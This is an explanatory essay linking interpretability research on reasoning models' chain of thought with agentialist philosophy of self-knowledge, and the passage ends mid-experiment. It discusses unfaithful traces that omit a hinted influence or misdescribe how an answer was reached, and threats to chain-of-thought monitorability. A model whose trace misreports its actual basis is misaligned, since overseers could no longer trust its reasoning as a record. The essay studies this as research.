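# Whether chain-of-thought deliberation settles a reasoning model's answer

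## How a reasoning model gets from a question to an answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long stretch of text, called the chain of thought or trace, before it answers. Suppose someone asks such a model which organelle is the powerhouse of the cell and gives four options: (A) the nucleus, (B) the ribosome, (C) the mitochondrion and (D) the Golgi apparatus. The question is easy for anyone who remembers school biology, but the model may still write several lines before answering. It might write that the nucleus holds the DNA, ribosomes build proteins, mitochondria produce most of the cell's ATP and the Golgi apparatus packages proteins, so the mitochondrion looks right, but that it should go over the options again. Then it answers C.

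Those lines may have decided the answer, so that different lines would have led to a different answer. Or the model may have already settled on C when the question ended, and the lines described a choice they didn't affect. The text reads the same in both cases. *Reasoning Theater*, from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, summarizes experiments by Siddharth Boppana and colleagues. The experiments suggest that the second case is common on questions like this one, where recall is enough.

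Agentialism, a view in the philosophy of mind, holds that people know their own beliefs and intentions by forming them for reasons, not by observing them. If that is right, a model's final answer could have the authority of a person's statement of their own belief or intention only if the model's own deliberation settled that answer rather than just narrating a choice.

### Generating text one token at a time

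A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *Cartridges* (2025) describes how the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer mixes information between positions in the text and updates the vector at each position. The vectors computed along the way are called activations, and one run through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, samples one token, appends it to the text and begins the next pass. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and it produces everything the model writes, including both the reasoning trace and the answer.

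Attention mixes information between positions. In each layer, every position has a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. To update the newest position, the layer compares that position's query with the key of each position j up to and including the newest, gives position j a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the length of the vectors, and adds up the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier positions do not change, so the model stores them in the KV cache and computes only the new ones at each step, as *Beyond Speedup* (2026) explains. A new token therefore depends on both the earlier words and the stored results of the model's computation at each of them.

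A reasoning model first processes the whole prompt and caches keys and values for the question. It then writes a marker that opens the thinking segment, the trace, a marker that closes the segment, and the answer. The model has therefore computed activations at every layer for every word of the question before it writes the first word of the trace. When it writes the answer, it can attend to positions in the trace, the question, or both, so the architecture does not require the answer to follow from the trace.

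Chance comes in at only one place. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the cache as a state that the old state and the newly drawn token fully determine. Two runs on the same question start from the same state and can part ways only through the tokens the model happens to draw. If a model answers B in half its runs and C in the other half, the split must come from words it wrote in the trace or from the draw of the answer token itself. (Agreement between runs is harder to interpret: a hundred different traces might all have led to C, or none of them might have mattered.)

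### A written and an unwritten route

Within a single pass through the model, information can move from earlier positions to later ones and from lower layers to higher ones, but not from higher layers to lower ones. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the written chain of thought is the only way for information to get back to lower layers. According to He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, a model with L layers can perform at most L sequential steps in a single pass, and a longer prompt adds parallel computation but no further sequential steps. The model gets more sequential steps by writing a token and feeding it back in, so T written tokens allow T passes in sequence.

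In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) gave a reasoning model sums such as 204 + 443, which it typically worked out in the trace by adding one part of the second number at a time: 204 + 400 = 604, then 604 + 40 = 644, then 644 + 3 = 647. Suppose the model has 36 layers and the result 604 first forms in layer 30. If the model does not write it down, later positions can use it only from layer 31 onward, which leaves six layers for the rest of the sum. If the model writes 604 in the trace, the next pass reads it as input and has all 36 layers to work with. Korbak and colleagues compare this written route to working memory.

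The model may not need the written trace for three-digit addition, which is why Kang and colleagues chose it. The model might compute 647 directly from the two numbers in the question, keep the result in its activations, and use it when it reaches the answer position. The figures 604 and 644 would then be correct but would not contribute to the answer. This unwritten route looks even easier for the powerhouse question, since the association between mitochondria and that phrase is about as common as any in biology. The route also remains available after the trace begins. During each pass that produces a trace token, the model can keep processing the question in its activations, so an answer may form while the model writes the trace without depending on the trace's words.

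Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, gives a precise form to the distinction between the written and unwritten routes to an answer. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) applied it to language models. The indirect effect is how much the answer changes when the question stays the same but the reasoning is swapped for the reasoning that belongs to an altered question. It is the average of Y₀₀ − Y₀₁, where Y₀₀ is the model's answer to the original question with the original reasoning, and Y₀₁ is its answer to the same question with the altered question's reasoning. The direct effect is how much the answer changes when the reasoning stays the same but the question is swapped. For example, if a model is given the question 204 + 443 with the reasoning for 304 + 443, it is following the written route if it answers 747 and the unwritten one if it still answers 647.

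In most real cases, the answer probably depends partly on the written reasoning and partly on memory. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, interfered with both in a range of open-weight reasoning models, using multiple-choice questions that each model had originally answered correctly. To interfere with the written reasoning, they added a misleading remark to the end of the trace, such as a claim that a reliable expert suggests B. To interfere with memory, they fine-tuned the model to associate that exact question with a wrong answer. Each manipulation changed some answers in every setting they tried. When both pointed to the same wrong answer, the model gave it more often than under either manipulation alone. When they pointed to different wrong answers, some responses matched the remark and others matched the fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning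 and retrieval from memory operate simultaneously.

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data when applied to a single answer. The combined rate would also be higher if some questions were vulnerable only to the remark and others only to the implanted memory, so that only one route operated in each case. The implanted association is also probably stronger than an ordinary memory. The experiment does establish that neither route accounts for all the answers, and the architecture allows both on every question. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) offers consistent evidence from inside the model. The internal features it singled out had similar causal effects whether the model reasoned in writing first or predicted the answer directly.

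The words of a trace might affect the answer through something other than their meaning. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory. He hypothesizes that the tokens make a good answer more likely to surface, and that it hardly matters which words they are. Korbak and colleagues allow that a model could in principle use tokens with meanings nobody else can decode, though they expect training on human text to keep usage close to ordinary language. If a trace worked like mumbling, it would help cause the answer, but it would be odd to say that the reasons written in it had settled the answer.

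### What the training rewards

Both routes are open, and training mostly does not try to favor traces that record how the model got its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the best-documented case, describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained two reasoning models. The reward for the earlier one, R1-Zero, gave equal weight to a correct final answer, which a program could check, and to placing the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek deliberately did not constrain what the reasoning contained.

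For each question, the model writes 16 complete outputs, and each gets a reward r. The training algorithm then computes an advantage for each output, (r − mean)/(standard deviation), over the group of 16, and makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. If all 16 have the right format and four reach the correct answer, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0 gives a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct output then gets an advantage of roughly +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole output, so every step in it receives the same credit, whether or not that step helped produce the answer.

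If all 16 outputs answer C when the powerhouse question goes through the same procedure, every reward equals the mean, so the reward does not shape the trace. The model learned whatever it writes there elsewhere, from harder questions or from human text. On hard questions, the reward does shape the trace. R1-Zero's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training while its responses grew steadily longer, though nobody instructed it to write more. Where right answers come mainly from good reasoning, rewarding right answers indirectly rewards good reasoning, and written reasoning that produces the answer is also a fair record of how the model reached it. Outcome-based training therefore gives a reason to expect traces to be useful, and to be accurate only where accuracy makes them useful. It gives no general reason to think that traces are fiction.

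In practice, training can also shape the trace directly. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the final R1 model DeepSeek first fine-tuned on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like thinking, then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. That reward slightly lowered performance. A reward for helpfulness applied only to the final summary, while one for harmlessness covered the whole response, including the trace. None of these measures checks the trace against the process that produced the answer. Korbak and colleagues add that training on answers can affect the trace indirectly, because largely the same weights produce both, so a model that learns to make its answers look good may do the same with its traces. Graders can also see the trace by accident, which *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*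 (2026) lists among the threats to informative traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) departs from the usual approach and argues that developers should explicitly train traces to be informative about what the model will do.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw traces of their reasoning models, as Quanta Magazine notes. Outside researchers therefore do much of their work on open-weight models such as R1, whose traces and activations they can record and alter.

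### Four tools for telling the routes apart

A probe is a small classifier that reads a piece of information from a model's activations. To build one for the powerhouse question, a researcher would collect a thousand other four-option questions, record the model's activations at the last word of each, and note which letter the model eventually gave. The researcher would train the probe to predict the letter from the activations, then apply it to the powerhouse question before the model has written anything. If the probe gives C a probability of 95%, and its predictions are also reliable on other questions left out of its training, then the activations already contained information about the coming answer. This doesn't establish whether the model uses that information, because the probe only reads the activations.

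Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. The researcher picks a direction v in the space of activations, for example the average activation before answers of C minus the average before answers of B, and changes the activation h to h + αv, where α sets how much of v is added. If subtracting v changes the answer from C to B, the activations along v can affect the answer. Kang and colleagues use a closely related method, copying activations at a chosen layer from one run into another. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) covers another use of injection, in which researchers insert "thoughts" into a model to test its capacity for introspection.

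Forced answering doesn't require access to activations. The researcher cuts the trace off partway, closes the thinking segment and makes the model answer immediately. For the organelle question, the researcher might cut the trace after zero, two and four sentences. If the model answers C all three times, it could have given its final answer without the rest of the trace. If it answers A, A and C, its answer changed between the second sentence and the fourth. But the interruption is artificial, and a forced answer may be a guess that the model would have dropped if it had continued.

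Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as systems that show their working. Faithfulness is the degree to which that working, or trace, reflects what produced the answer. For example, the prompt for the organelle question might include a remark that a professor favors the ribosome. The model answers "ribosome" and justifies this in its trace by the energy that protein synthesis requires, without mentioning the professor. If the model would have answered "mitochondrion" without the remark, the trace has left out a decisive influence. The trace may still have helped to cause the answer, because the remark could have taken effect through the bad argument about protein synthesis. Some studies measure faithfulness by whether a trace mentions such influences and others by whether the answer changes when the trace does, so the same trace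 can fail one test and pass the other.

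## What agentialism requires of a verdict

A trace can affect a model's answer, or correctly describe what produced that answer, even if the model did not make up its mind by writing the trace. Philosophers have studied the same distinction in people for decades, mostly while asking how people know what they believe and intend without observing themselves.

### Making up one's mind

A person answers the question "do I believe that p?" by considering whether p is true. Philosophers call this transparency. In Gareth Evans's standard example, from 1982, a woman who is asked whether she believes that there will be a third world war thinks about armies, alliances and governments. She doesn't look inward or review what she has said about war in the past. This is odd, because whether she believes there will be a war and whether there will be one are questions about different subjects. *The Puzzle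 of Transparency* points out that if p is not about anyone's state of mind, it is unclear how a person could learn anything about her own from evidence about p. Evans did little to explain this. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), an overview on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, names seven philosophers who have since offered their own accounts.

Richard Moran's account has been especially influential. He holds that the woman can answer a question about her mind by thinking about war because her thinking settles what she believes. When she concludes that there will be no war, she forms the belief by reaching that conclusion, rather than finding evidence of a belief she already had. If she then says "I believe there won't be a war", her statement is an avowal, which means that she bases it on reasons that concern war and commits herself to its being true. If she instead said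 "judging by all the tins in my cellar, I must believe there will be a war", she would be making a report, which she could equally make about a neighbor.

Critics asked Moran why this procedure should yield knowledge, and Brie Gertler reconstructs his reply in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency*. A rational agent has the right to assume that her deliberation shapes her beliefs, because she could not make sense of deliberating otherwise. The same assumption entitles her to answer a question about what she believes by considering the matter itself. Gertler defines agentialism as the view that, in the central cases, knowledge of one's own attitudes rests on an entitlement that comes from rational agency and that no amount of evidence or reliability can replace. The view concerns beliefs and intentions, which people hold for reasons. Agentialists allow that a person may know some of her beliefs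 only by observing them, but they regard her as alienated from those beliefs.

Moran supports the view with a thought experiment, which Victoria McGeer retells in *The Moral Development of First-Person Authority*. A woman has complete, accurate and reliable access to everything in her own mind, but that access gives her no power over what comes and goes there. She relates to her beliefs as a telepath would relate to someone else's. "Whatever drum she is marching to, it is not of her beating," McGeer writes. A model that could read its own activations perfectly would be in the same position. It could always predict its answer, but on Moran's view it would still lack the authority of someone who had decided what to answer.

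Other philosophers accept transparency but leave agency out of their accounts. Alex Byrne, in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency*, extends a transparent account from belief to mental states in general, and criticizes the version in Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). According to Gertler, these philosophers think looking outward gives self-knowledge because it is a reliable or safe way to tell what one believes.

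### Where the agentialists differ

Gertler counts Tyler Burge, Moran, Akeel Bilgrami and Matthew Boyle as agentialists. All four connect self-knowledge with the ability to bring attitudes into line with reasons and to commit oneself to those attitudes by avowing them. But agentialist accounts differ about when in a belief's history agency is involved.

Burge looks at the moment when a person criticizes a belief she already has. As Gertler reconstructs his argument, rational agents are obliged to satisfy certain norms, such as fitting their beliefs to the evidence. To do so, they have to examine their beliefs critically, which Burge holds they can do only if they know those beliefs in some way other than observation. Since nobody is obliged to do the impossible, rational agents must be able to know their beliefs in that way.

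The argument depends mostly on the premise about observation, which Burge defends with the example of a juror. The juror knows that he believes the defendant is guilty. He reviews the evidence and finds it very weak, but he still holds the belief and has to work out how to get rid of it. Burge thinks that in genuine critical reasoning, seeing that a belief lacks support is enough to remove it.

Boyle thinks people exercise agency in holding a belief as well as in forming it. As Campbell and Greenberg (2023) describe his view in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, a person actively maintains a belief, which lasts because she continues to endorse the proposition as one to believe. On this view, a woman who decided years ago that her brother was honest is exercising her agency today in still thinking so.

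McGeer pays more attention to what a person does after reaching a conclusion. She says people have "maker's knowledge" of their minds. Someone who says she isn't angry with a friend commits herself to behaving accordingly, and if she snaps at him she can apologize, explain herself or take the claim back. Her authority lies in her ability to make her words and actions match. McGeer calls Moran a "deliberative purist" because he holds that a rational person who has reasoned to a conclusion needs to do nothing more to believe it.

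McGeer thinks this standard doesn't suit human beings. A beginner pilot may know that she should trust her instruments over her gut, and that under stress she may follow her gut anyway, so she does well to have a warning buzzer or an attentive co-pilot. Moran would take her need for such help as a sign of alienation, while McGeer sees using it as part of governing oneself well. She adds that a person whose attitudes always follow her reasoning may just be good at arguing herself into things.

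Pamela Hieronymi describes believing as settling a question for oneself, which makes the believer answerable for the answer. In *Making Up Your Mind* (2016), Philip Pettit argues that people could not use language to communicate attitudes unless they formed beliefs in what they truthfully assert on the basis of careful assent. Other things being equal, people can therefore learn what they believe by seeing what they assent to. Pettit's argument relies on a creature constructed so that careful assent brings belief with it, so a language model does not satisfy his account just by producing assertions. Whether a reasoning model is such a creature is in doubt.

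### Three conditions

The three conditions below for a verdict are a reconstruction from these agentialists' accounts, none of which presents them as a list. The conditions separate things that usually occur together in people.

The causal condition is that the verdict depends on the deliberation, so that different deliberation would have led to a different verdict. It comes from Moran's idea that the conclusion of a person's reasoning makes it the case that she believes it. Gertler illustrates the condition with two versions of Burge's juror. The deliberative juror believes that the defendant is guilty, realizes on review that the evidence is weak, and immediately stops believing in the defendant's guilt. The detached juror notices the same weakness but still thinks of the defendant as guilty. His review, however careful and sincere, did not change his belief.

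On an evenly balanced question, a model might write a trace in favor of one option and then choose that option. If it would have chosen the same option after an equally good trace in favor of the other, it would fail in the same way as the detached juror.

"Different deliberation" should mean deliberation that differs in ways that bear on the question, since a juror who reads the witness statements in another order should reach the same verdict. A verdict can also have a backup cause. Suppose a juror reasons her way to an acquittal, but would have acquitted anyway because the defendant reminds her of her son. Her reasoning produced the verdict, but altering that reasoning would not have changed it. Models may often be in this position, since an answer that the trace produces may also be available from memory. If an answer stays the same when the trace is changed, that is therefore evidence,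 but not proof, that the trace didn't decide it.

The rational condition is that the considerations weighed affect the verdict because of how they bear on the question. The deliberative juror meets this condition too, since she drops her belief on the grounds that the evidence for it is weak. The detached juror eventually shakes his belief as well, by repeatedly imagining the defendant asleep in bed at the time of the crime. His verdict now depends on something he did in his head for a good reason, but he fails the condition because imagining the defendant asleep is not evidence that the defendant was asleep.

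### Why it isn't enough for deliberation to cause the verdict

The causal condition may not be enough by itself, even if the thinker found a good reason and that reason caused the verdict. Philosophers of action have a standard objection, called deviant causation, that a reason can cause what it supports by the wrong route.

Suppose a juror works out that the defendant's alibi is false, which is a good reason to suspect him. But the juror can't bear being lied to, and his anger convinces him that the man is guilty. He would have been just as angry, and just as sure, if the defendant had lied about his age. The juror's deliberation caused his verdict, and he would have reached a different one if he hadn't discovered that the alibi was false, but the verdict still isn't based on the reason he found.

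The missing element is the basing relation, epistemologists' term for the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. In *The Role of Memory in Agential Self-Knowledge*, Sorgiovanni (2020) uses a mirage to distinguish the reasons why someone believes something from her own reasons for believing it. The play of light on a hot day may be among the reasons why a driver believes there is water on the road ahead, but it isn't her reason for believing it, because it is not a consideration that convinces her. Her own reasons, which Sorgiovanni calls motivating reasons, need not be good ones. A juror who misunderstands a statistic and convicts on that basis has reasoned badly but still meets the rational condition.

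Someone who believes whatever comforts her does not meet agentialism's requirement. Gertler describes a woman who has trained herself to accept comforting thoughts and reject upsetting ones until doing so is second nature. Her beliefs respond directly to what she counts as a reason, but comfort has no bearing on whether a thought is true. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) hold that affirming something counts as judging it only if the thinker aims to get its truth value right, and that otherwise it is storytelling or conjecture.

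It is hard to say in general what the right route from a reason to a belief is. Campbell and Greenberg quote an attempt by Conor McHugh, for whom a response is active if it makes sense from the thinker's own point of view and its making sense is what brings it about, "in a causally non-deviant way". The last phrase leaves open which causal routes are non-deviant. Burge asks for an immediate and rationally necessary connection between reviewing a belief and revising it, and he thinks merely causal relations are too brute to supply one. Gertler replies that a causal relation can itself be rational. She thinks it is enough that the realization that a belief lacks support directly removes the belief, and that the removal accords with the norm that beliefs should fit the evidence. Her answer matters for the study of models because experiments on a model can reveal only causal dependence. If Burge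 were right, it would be hard to see how any such experiment could show that a model met the rational condition.

The case of the angry juror suggests a practical test, which is to keep the cause of an answer and change its relevance. Take the sum 204 + 443 from the previous section, with a trace that works its way to 647. Suppose the model simply copies the last three-digit number in its trace. The trace then determines the answer, and a different trace would have led to a different answer. But the model picks the number by its position in the text, regardless of whether it is the result of the addition, so it would just as readily answer 747 after a trace that ended "so the total is 647, and certainly not 747".

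If traces work like mumbling, as Subbarao Kambhampati suspects, they fail the rational condition too. The case of the professor who favors the ribosome is harder to judge. To tell whether the argument about protein synthesis convinced the model, a researcher would need to know if the answer would have changed had that argument contained a flaw or had there been a better case for the mitochondrion.

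### What a verdict commits the thinker to

Under the commitment condition, reaching the verdict must close the question and govern what the thinker then says and does. A juror meets this condition if she concludes that the evidence is too weak, votes to acquit and argues for acquittal in the jury room. Moran borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre the example of a gambler who fails it. The gambler concludes that he should give up gambling, then studies his own psychology to predict whether he will. As Moran sees it, the gambler treats his best reasons as if they left open what he will end up doing, and nobody can keep treating his reasons this way and still think of himself as deliberating.

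Shah and Velleman describe a similar failure with belief. An anxious passenger concludes by reasoning that her plane won't crash, but finds that she still believes it will. She could truthfully say "the plane will be safe, but I don't believe it", although the remark sounds absurd. Her judgment hasn't become a belief because an irrational phobia had more influence on what she believes.

In a model, the clearest failure would be a trace that concludes B followed by an answer of C. A model acting as an agent could also settle on one plan in its trace and carry out another. A model that had to restate its conclusion every few lines to stick to it would be a harder case, and Moran and McGeer would probably disagree about it. McGeer's pilot needs a buzzer to stick to her judgment about the instruments, and McGeer doesn't think this lessens her authority.

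The condition allows a reasoner to check an answer before settling on it. Shah and Velleman imagine someone who adds a long column of numbers, gets 1,234, and says that she suspects that is the sum but won't believe it until she has checked. She accepts the total as a hypothesis. Unlike holding a false belief, holding a false hypothesis violates no standard until its falsity becomes evident. But she can claim this leniency only if she looks for chances to find the total wrong. A model that reaches 1,234 and writes that it should double-check may be doing the same. But if no result of the check could change its answer, it doesn't hold 1,234 as a hypothesis, whatever it writes in its trace.

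### Whether agency does any work

Gertler accepts that treating a belief as one's own commitment differs from merely noticing that one has it, but she denies that the difference depends on how a person knows about the belief. She compares this to the case of Sebastian Gallegos, a US Marine who lost an arm in Afghanistan and had to learn to use a prosthetic that responds to nerve signals. Before the injury, seeing his commanding officer would have given him a reason to salute, and he would simply have saluted. With the prosthetic, he first has to think about flexing a biceps he no longer has.

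Before the injury, Gallegos could salute directly on the basis of his reasons, which Gertler calls occupying the agential position on saluting. Unlike the detached juror, the deliberative juror occupies that position on revising her belief. Gertler argues that a person can occupy it even if she knows about the belief only empirically, for example through introspection.

If Gertler is right, a model's ability to decide could be separate from its ability to know what it has decided. It might settle its answers by deliberating but learn what they were through a reliable internal detector, or it might have an excellent detector without settling anything. The three conditions would still describe what it takes for deliberation to decide a verdict, but they wouldn't explain why the speaker has any special authority about it.

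Campbell and Greenberg raise a different objection, the Agentialist Dilemma. Agency doesn't bring self-knowledge by itself, since a person may learn that she is standing on a cat's tail only when the cat shrieks. Agentialists therefore have to say which kind of agency does. Someone who is intentionally stockpiling baked beans knows this without observing herself, so agentialists might say that believing is intentional in the same way. But that implies an implausible ability to choose what to believe. Campbell and Greenberg call this the Problem of Strength. If agentialists settle for something weaker, such as responsiveness to reasons, that seems to explain everything without any appeal to agency. This is the Problem of Redundancy.

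Antonia Peacocke tries to avoid both problems. On her account, a person can intentionally set about judging whether there will be a war, though she can't choose which way to judge. Because she knows she is doing this, she knows that the answer that comes to mind is a judgment. Campbell and Greenberg reply with the case of a worried inquirer. She concludes that there will be a war, thinks in horror "surely there won't be a third world war!", goes back over her evidence, and concludes again that there will. All three thoughts occur during the same intentional task, but the middle one isn't a judgment, so she can't tell from the task alone which thoughts are her verdicts. If she can tell through her practical knowledge, then she must be intentionally judging that there will be a war, which Peacocke denies is possible. If she is simply conscious of her judgments as judgments, then the intentional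 task isn't needed to explain how she knows which thoughts they are.

The example also applies to traces. A sentence such as "so it must be B" may be a verdict or a thought the model is only trying out, and its wording doesn't determine which.

Boyle's account faces the Problem of Redundancy. If a belief depends on the believer's self-conscious endorsement, that endorsement can explain her self-knowledge whether or not we call it agency. A defender of Boyle could answer that such endorsement simply is agency. Campbell and Greenberg doubt this, because a philosopher who denies that believing is a form of agency may be mistaken but isn't confused, whereas it would be confused to deny that carrying out an intention is a form of agency.

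They don't claim to have refuted agentialism, and they agree with its supporters that people are not mere spectators of their own minds. They suggest a broader category, rational subjectivity, for states that are neither active nor passive but belong to a person's rational point of view. Their objection barely weakens the three conditions, which concern what a verdict depends on and what follows from it. A researcher can test for both without first establishing that a language model is an agent.

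### The belief already held

All the cases so far involve a verdict that someone reaches or revises by thinking. But people answer most questions about their beliefs without deliberating, and Shah and Velleman argue that deliberation can be the wrong way to answer them. "Do I believe that p?" can mean "do I already believe it, before considering this question?" or "do I now believe it, as I answer?" They compare it with asking someone whether she intends to vote. She can decide on the spot and truthfully say that she now intends to, but she can't find out that way whether she intended to vote before she was asked.

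Deliberation is a good way to find out what one now believes, because it forms the belief, but it may alter a belief one already held. To identify an existing belief, Shah and Velleman suggest asking oneself the question without reasoning about it and noticing what one is spontaneously inclined to answer. Even that can mislead, since a first thought may not match the existing belief. Gertler adds, in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, that standing beliefs are arguably more central examples of belief than passing judgments are. An agentialist who could explain only fresh judgments would therefore leave out most of the subject.

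Moran (2012), in *Self-Knowledge, 'Transparency', and the Forms of Activity*, replied that a spontaneous answer can't be a mere reaction. Suppose someone asks a man what he believes the capital of Spain is, and he says "Madrid". Sorgiovanni quotes Moran's point that the word expresses a belief only if the man takes it to be true that Madrid is the capital. If it were just a noise triggered by the question, it wouldn't tell anyone what he believed. Moran concludes that even this answer engages the man's rational capacities and involves reflecting on the facts, though the reflection need not be explicit.

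Sorgiovanni accepts the first half of this reply and rejects the second. The man must hold it true that Madrid is the capital, but he needn't consider any reasons for it, even implicitly. He can just remember it, even if he has forgotten how he learned it. To explain how the man's answer can still involve his rational capacities, Sorgiovanni compares two models of memory. On the testimony model, memory works like an informant, presenting a proposition that the person must endorse before she believes it. On the judgment model, remembering something is already a way of endorsing it, so memory preserves the person's commitment along with the content.

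Sorgiovanni argues for the judgment model with an example. A student believes that the speed of sound is 343 m/s because her physics teacher told her so. Later she recalls the figure without thinking of the teacher, though she hasn't forgotten who told her. Her reason for believing it still seems to be what the teacher said. But on the testimony model, her reason is now that the figure came to mind. Her reason would have changed even though she hadn't lost confidence in the teacher or found better evidence. If recalling the figure counted as better evidence, she could have better grounds for her belief just by remembering what she had learned, which is absurd.

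The judgment model doesn't easily account for people who remember something correctly but don't believe it. Someone might recall that the Pacific is the largest ocean but distrust her memory too much to believe it. Sorgiovanni responds by limiting the model to paradigm cases of remembering. That is reasonable, but it means that a person can recall something without being committed to it.

### When an early answer would be a breach

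On Sorgiovanni's account, the man who says "Madrid" at once has his usual authority even though he didn't deliberate. A reasoning model whose activations already favor C at the end of the powerhouse question could be in a similar position. Agentialism allows it to give an answer it already had. The answer could also come from reasoning the model did without writing it down, and Moran's kind of agentialist doesn't require reasoning to be explicit.

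Having an answer before writing the trace need not disqualify the verdict either. Suppose a woman already believes that her train leaves at nine and looks at the timetable again. If a change in the timetable would have changed her mind, her belief now also rests on the second look. Similarly, a model could start with C, work through the options and answer C, and its verdict could still depend on the working.

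The comparison with human memory may not hold, though. The student's memory preserves a commitment she made because of what her teacher told her. A model acquired its association between mitochondria and the word "powerhouse" when training adjusted its weights to predict text. It is an open question whether anything in that process amounted to taking a claim to be true for a reason. If nothing did, the model's memory has no earlier commitment to preserve, and Sorgiovanni's defense wouldn't extend to its stored answers. The defense would apply more easily to an answer the model had worked out earlier in the same conversation and then recalled.

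An early answer would breach the conditions if it came from the wrong source or if nothing in the trace could change it. Suppose C was there early only because the prompt hinted at it. Then the answer was not based on any reason for C, either before or during the trace. Or suppose the trace raises an objection to C and grants that it is serious, but would end in C however strong the objection was. That model is in the detached juror's position. If the trace also describes the question as open throughout, the model resembles someone who says she is still checking her sum when no result could change her mind.

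A trace can also misdescribe the basis of a verdict that is otherwise sound. Suppose the man who remembered Madrid tells a friend he worked it out from the sizes of Spanish cities. He is as entitled to his belief as before, but his explanation is false. A trace has the same defect if it derives C from the functions of four organelles when the model retrieved C from memory. Finding C with a probe before the trace begins doesn't distinguish these cases, because C would be present early in all of them.

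## Answers that can be read before any reasoning is written

Probes can find a model's answer before the model writes any reasoning. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for these early answers in five small language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, two from the Gemma 2 family and three from the Qwen 2.5 family. These instruction-tuned models write a few lines of reasoning when asked, but they have not been trained to deliberate at length as reasoning models have.

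The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question. They had to spot anachronisms, such as a man speaking into his iPhone during the battle of Iwo Jima, and judge whether a statement followed from a few facts, for example about the order of three books on a shelf. They also judged whether an action was socially acceptable and whether a sentence about sport was plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues took the models' activations at the colon because it is the last token before the model starts writing.

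### A probe at the colon

At each layer, they averaged the activations for the training questions that the model went on to answer yes, did the same for the questions it answered no, and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

They then scored each new question by the cosine of the angle between its activation x and this direction:

s = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A high score predicts a yes. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions. The prompts randomized which answer was option A, so the probe had to predict the answer's meaning rather than just its letter.

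The AUC measures how well the probe works. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen question the model answers yes higher than one it answers no, so a useless probe gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Cox and colleagues report results from the layer that did best on the test questions, which makes the probe look slightly better than it is. The table gives the range across the five models, except in the accuracy column, which gives an average. The last two columns concern edits to the reasoning.

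| Task | Change in accuracy from reasoning | AUC before reasoning | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | +1.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social judgments | −0.2 points | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +9.4 points | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | +9.7 points | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms and social judgments, the probe separates the two answers almost perfectly, and reasoning barely improves average accuracy. On logical deduction, the probe does much worse and reasoning helps most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answers to the deduction questions while they write.

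That explanation fits the differences between tasks better than the differences between models. Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning on logic, going from 65% to 90%, yet its early answers were also the most readable, with an AUC of 0.88. Gemma 2 2B stayed at 62%, and its early answers were the least readable, with an AUC of 0.69. Some of the low AUCs may just mean a model was close to guessing. Its answer would then depend on which tokens it happened to draw, which nothing in its activations could predict.

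Early answers also seem to be rare on questions that take several steps. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) applied forced answering to two of the same models, Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, on arithmetic word problems. On problems they eventually got right, the models could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

### Replacing the reasoning

An answer that can be read before the reasoning may not influence the final one, so Cox and colleagues tested whether the final answer depended on the reasoning. For each of 20 combinations of model and task, they took 50 correct responses, replaced the reasoning with three dots, and had the model answer immediately. In 18 combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The two exceptions were both on the sports task, where 52% of Gemma 2 9B's answers and 32% of Qwen 2.5 1.5B's changed.

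This is a less direct test of whether the model forms its answer before the reasoning than Cox and colleagues consider it to be. The model still has the question in its context after the dots, so it could first work out the answer then. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B changed none of its 50 answers, even though the probe's AUC for that model and task was only 0.69. Either the model worked those answers out after the dots, or it had them earlier in a form that the probe missed.

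The other edit inserted bad reasoning. GPT-5 changed a model's own text as little as possible so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. On anachronisms, where the early answers were among the most readable, this changed more than half of the answers in every model. So a model can reach an answer without any reasoning, and a probe can read that answer almost perfectly, yet the model may still abandon it when the reasoning points the other way. Cox and colleagues say that the models hold such answers "defeasibly", meaning that the answers remain open to revision.

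### Pushing a model toward the other answer

Cox and colleagues then tested whether the direction w could affect the answer. They took questions that a model had answered correctly and added αw to the model's activations as it wrote. They chose the sign of α to push toward the wrong answer and increased its magnitude in steps of 2, up to 20.

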